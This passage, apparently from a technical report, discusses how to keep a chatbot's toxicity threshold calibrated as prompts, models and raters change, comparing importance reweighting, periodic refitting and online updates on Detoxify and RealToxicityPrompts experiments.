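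The researchers tested this with 40,000 scored examples from ordinary chatbot use and 38,961 unscored prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Detoxify supplied the toxicity scores. The actual median score on the provocative prompts was 0.00083. The bound was 0.00078 without reweighting, which was slightly too low, and 0.01541 with reweighting. The reweighted bound held, but it was almost 19 times the actual median, and the median is much easier to estimate than the tail.

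Reweighting fails if the calibration set has few prompts of a kind that has since become common. If one of 100 calibration prompts was about self-harm and 30% of prompts are now, that prompt gets a weight of 30 and determines the whole tail. If the calibration set had no self-harm prompts, reweighting can't help. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that capping large weights makes the estimate more stable but generally biases it.

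The method also assumes that a given prompt is as likely to lead to harm as before. That is reasonable if a chatbot gains a new group of users, but not if the developer has replaced the model or the raters have changed their standards. Chen and colleagues suggest reweighting as an extension of their fixed-threshold method but do not develop it.

### Refitting the threshold on recent ratings

An operator can refit the threshold periodically on new ratings without knowing what has changed, because the new calibration set reflects the current prompts, model and raters. But the threshold may be out of date between a change and the next refit.

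*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) compared a fixed threshold with refitting, reweighting and online updates. GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a toxicity classifier's scores again replaced human ratings. The prompts were divided into four blocks by toxicity, and the blocks were presented in every possible order. Each method had to estimate the level that only 10% of toxicity scores would exceed, so the test concerns VaR, not CVaR. The shift was demanding because the correct level was 0.004 in the mildest block and 0.583 in the most toxic one.

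In the 150 rounds after each change of block, 14.4% of scores exceeded the fixed level. Refitting the level after every round on the most recent 256 scores reduced this to 11.4%, and most of the online methods reduced it to between 9% and 10%. Once the online update was in place, giving more weight to past prompts that resembled the current one made almost no further difference. Even with online updates, about 12% of scores exceeded the level in the first 25 rounds after a change.

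The refitting in this test used a new score in every round, as the online methods did, so it was no cheaper. But in practice, operators can refit less often. Rating one response to each of 500 new prompts a month costs $105, which almost any operator can afford, and is probably enough if prompts change slowly. Online updates are worth their cost when harm can change within days and ratings arrive quickly. In either case, the operator should refit the threshold before releasing a new model or scorer, because the operator knows the change is coming and waiting for bad ratings would expose users to it.
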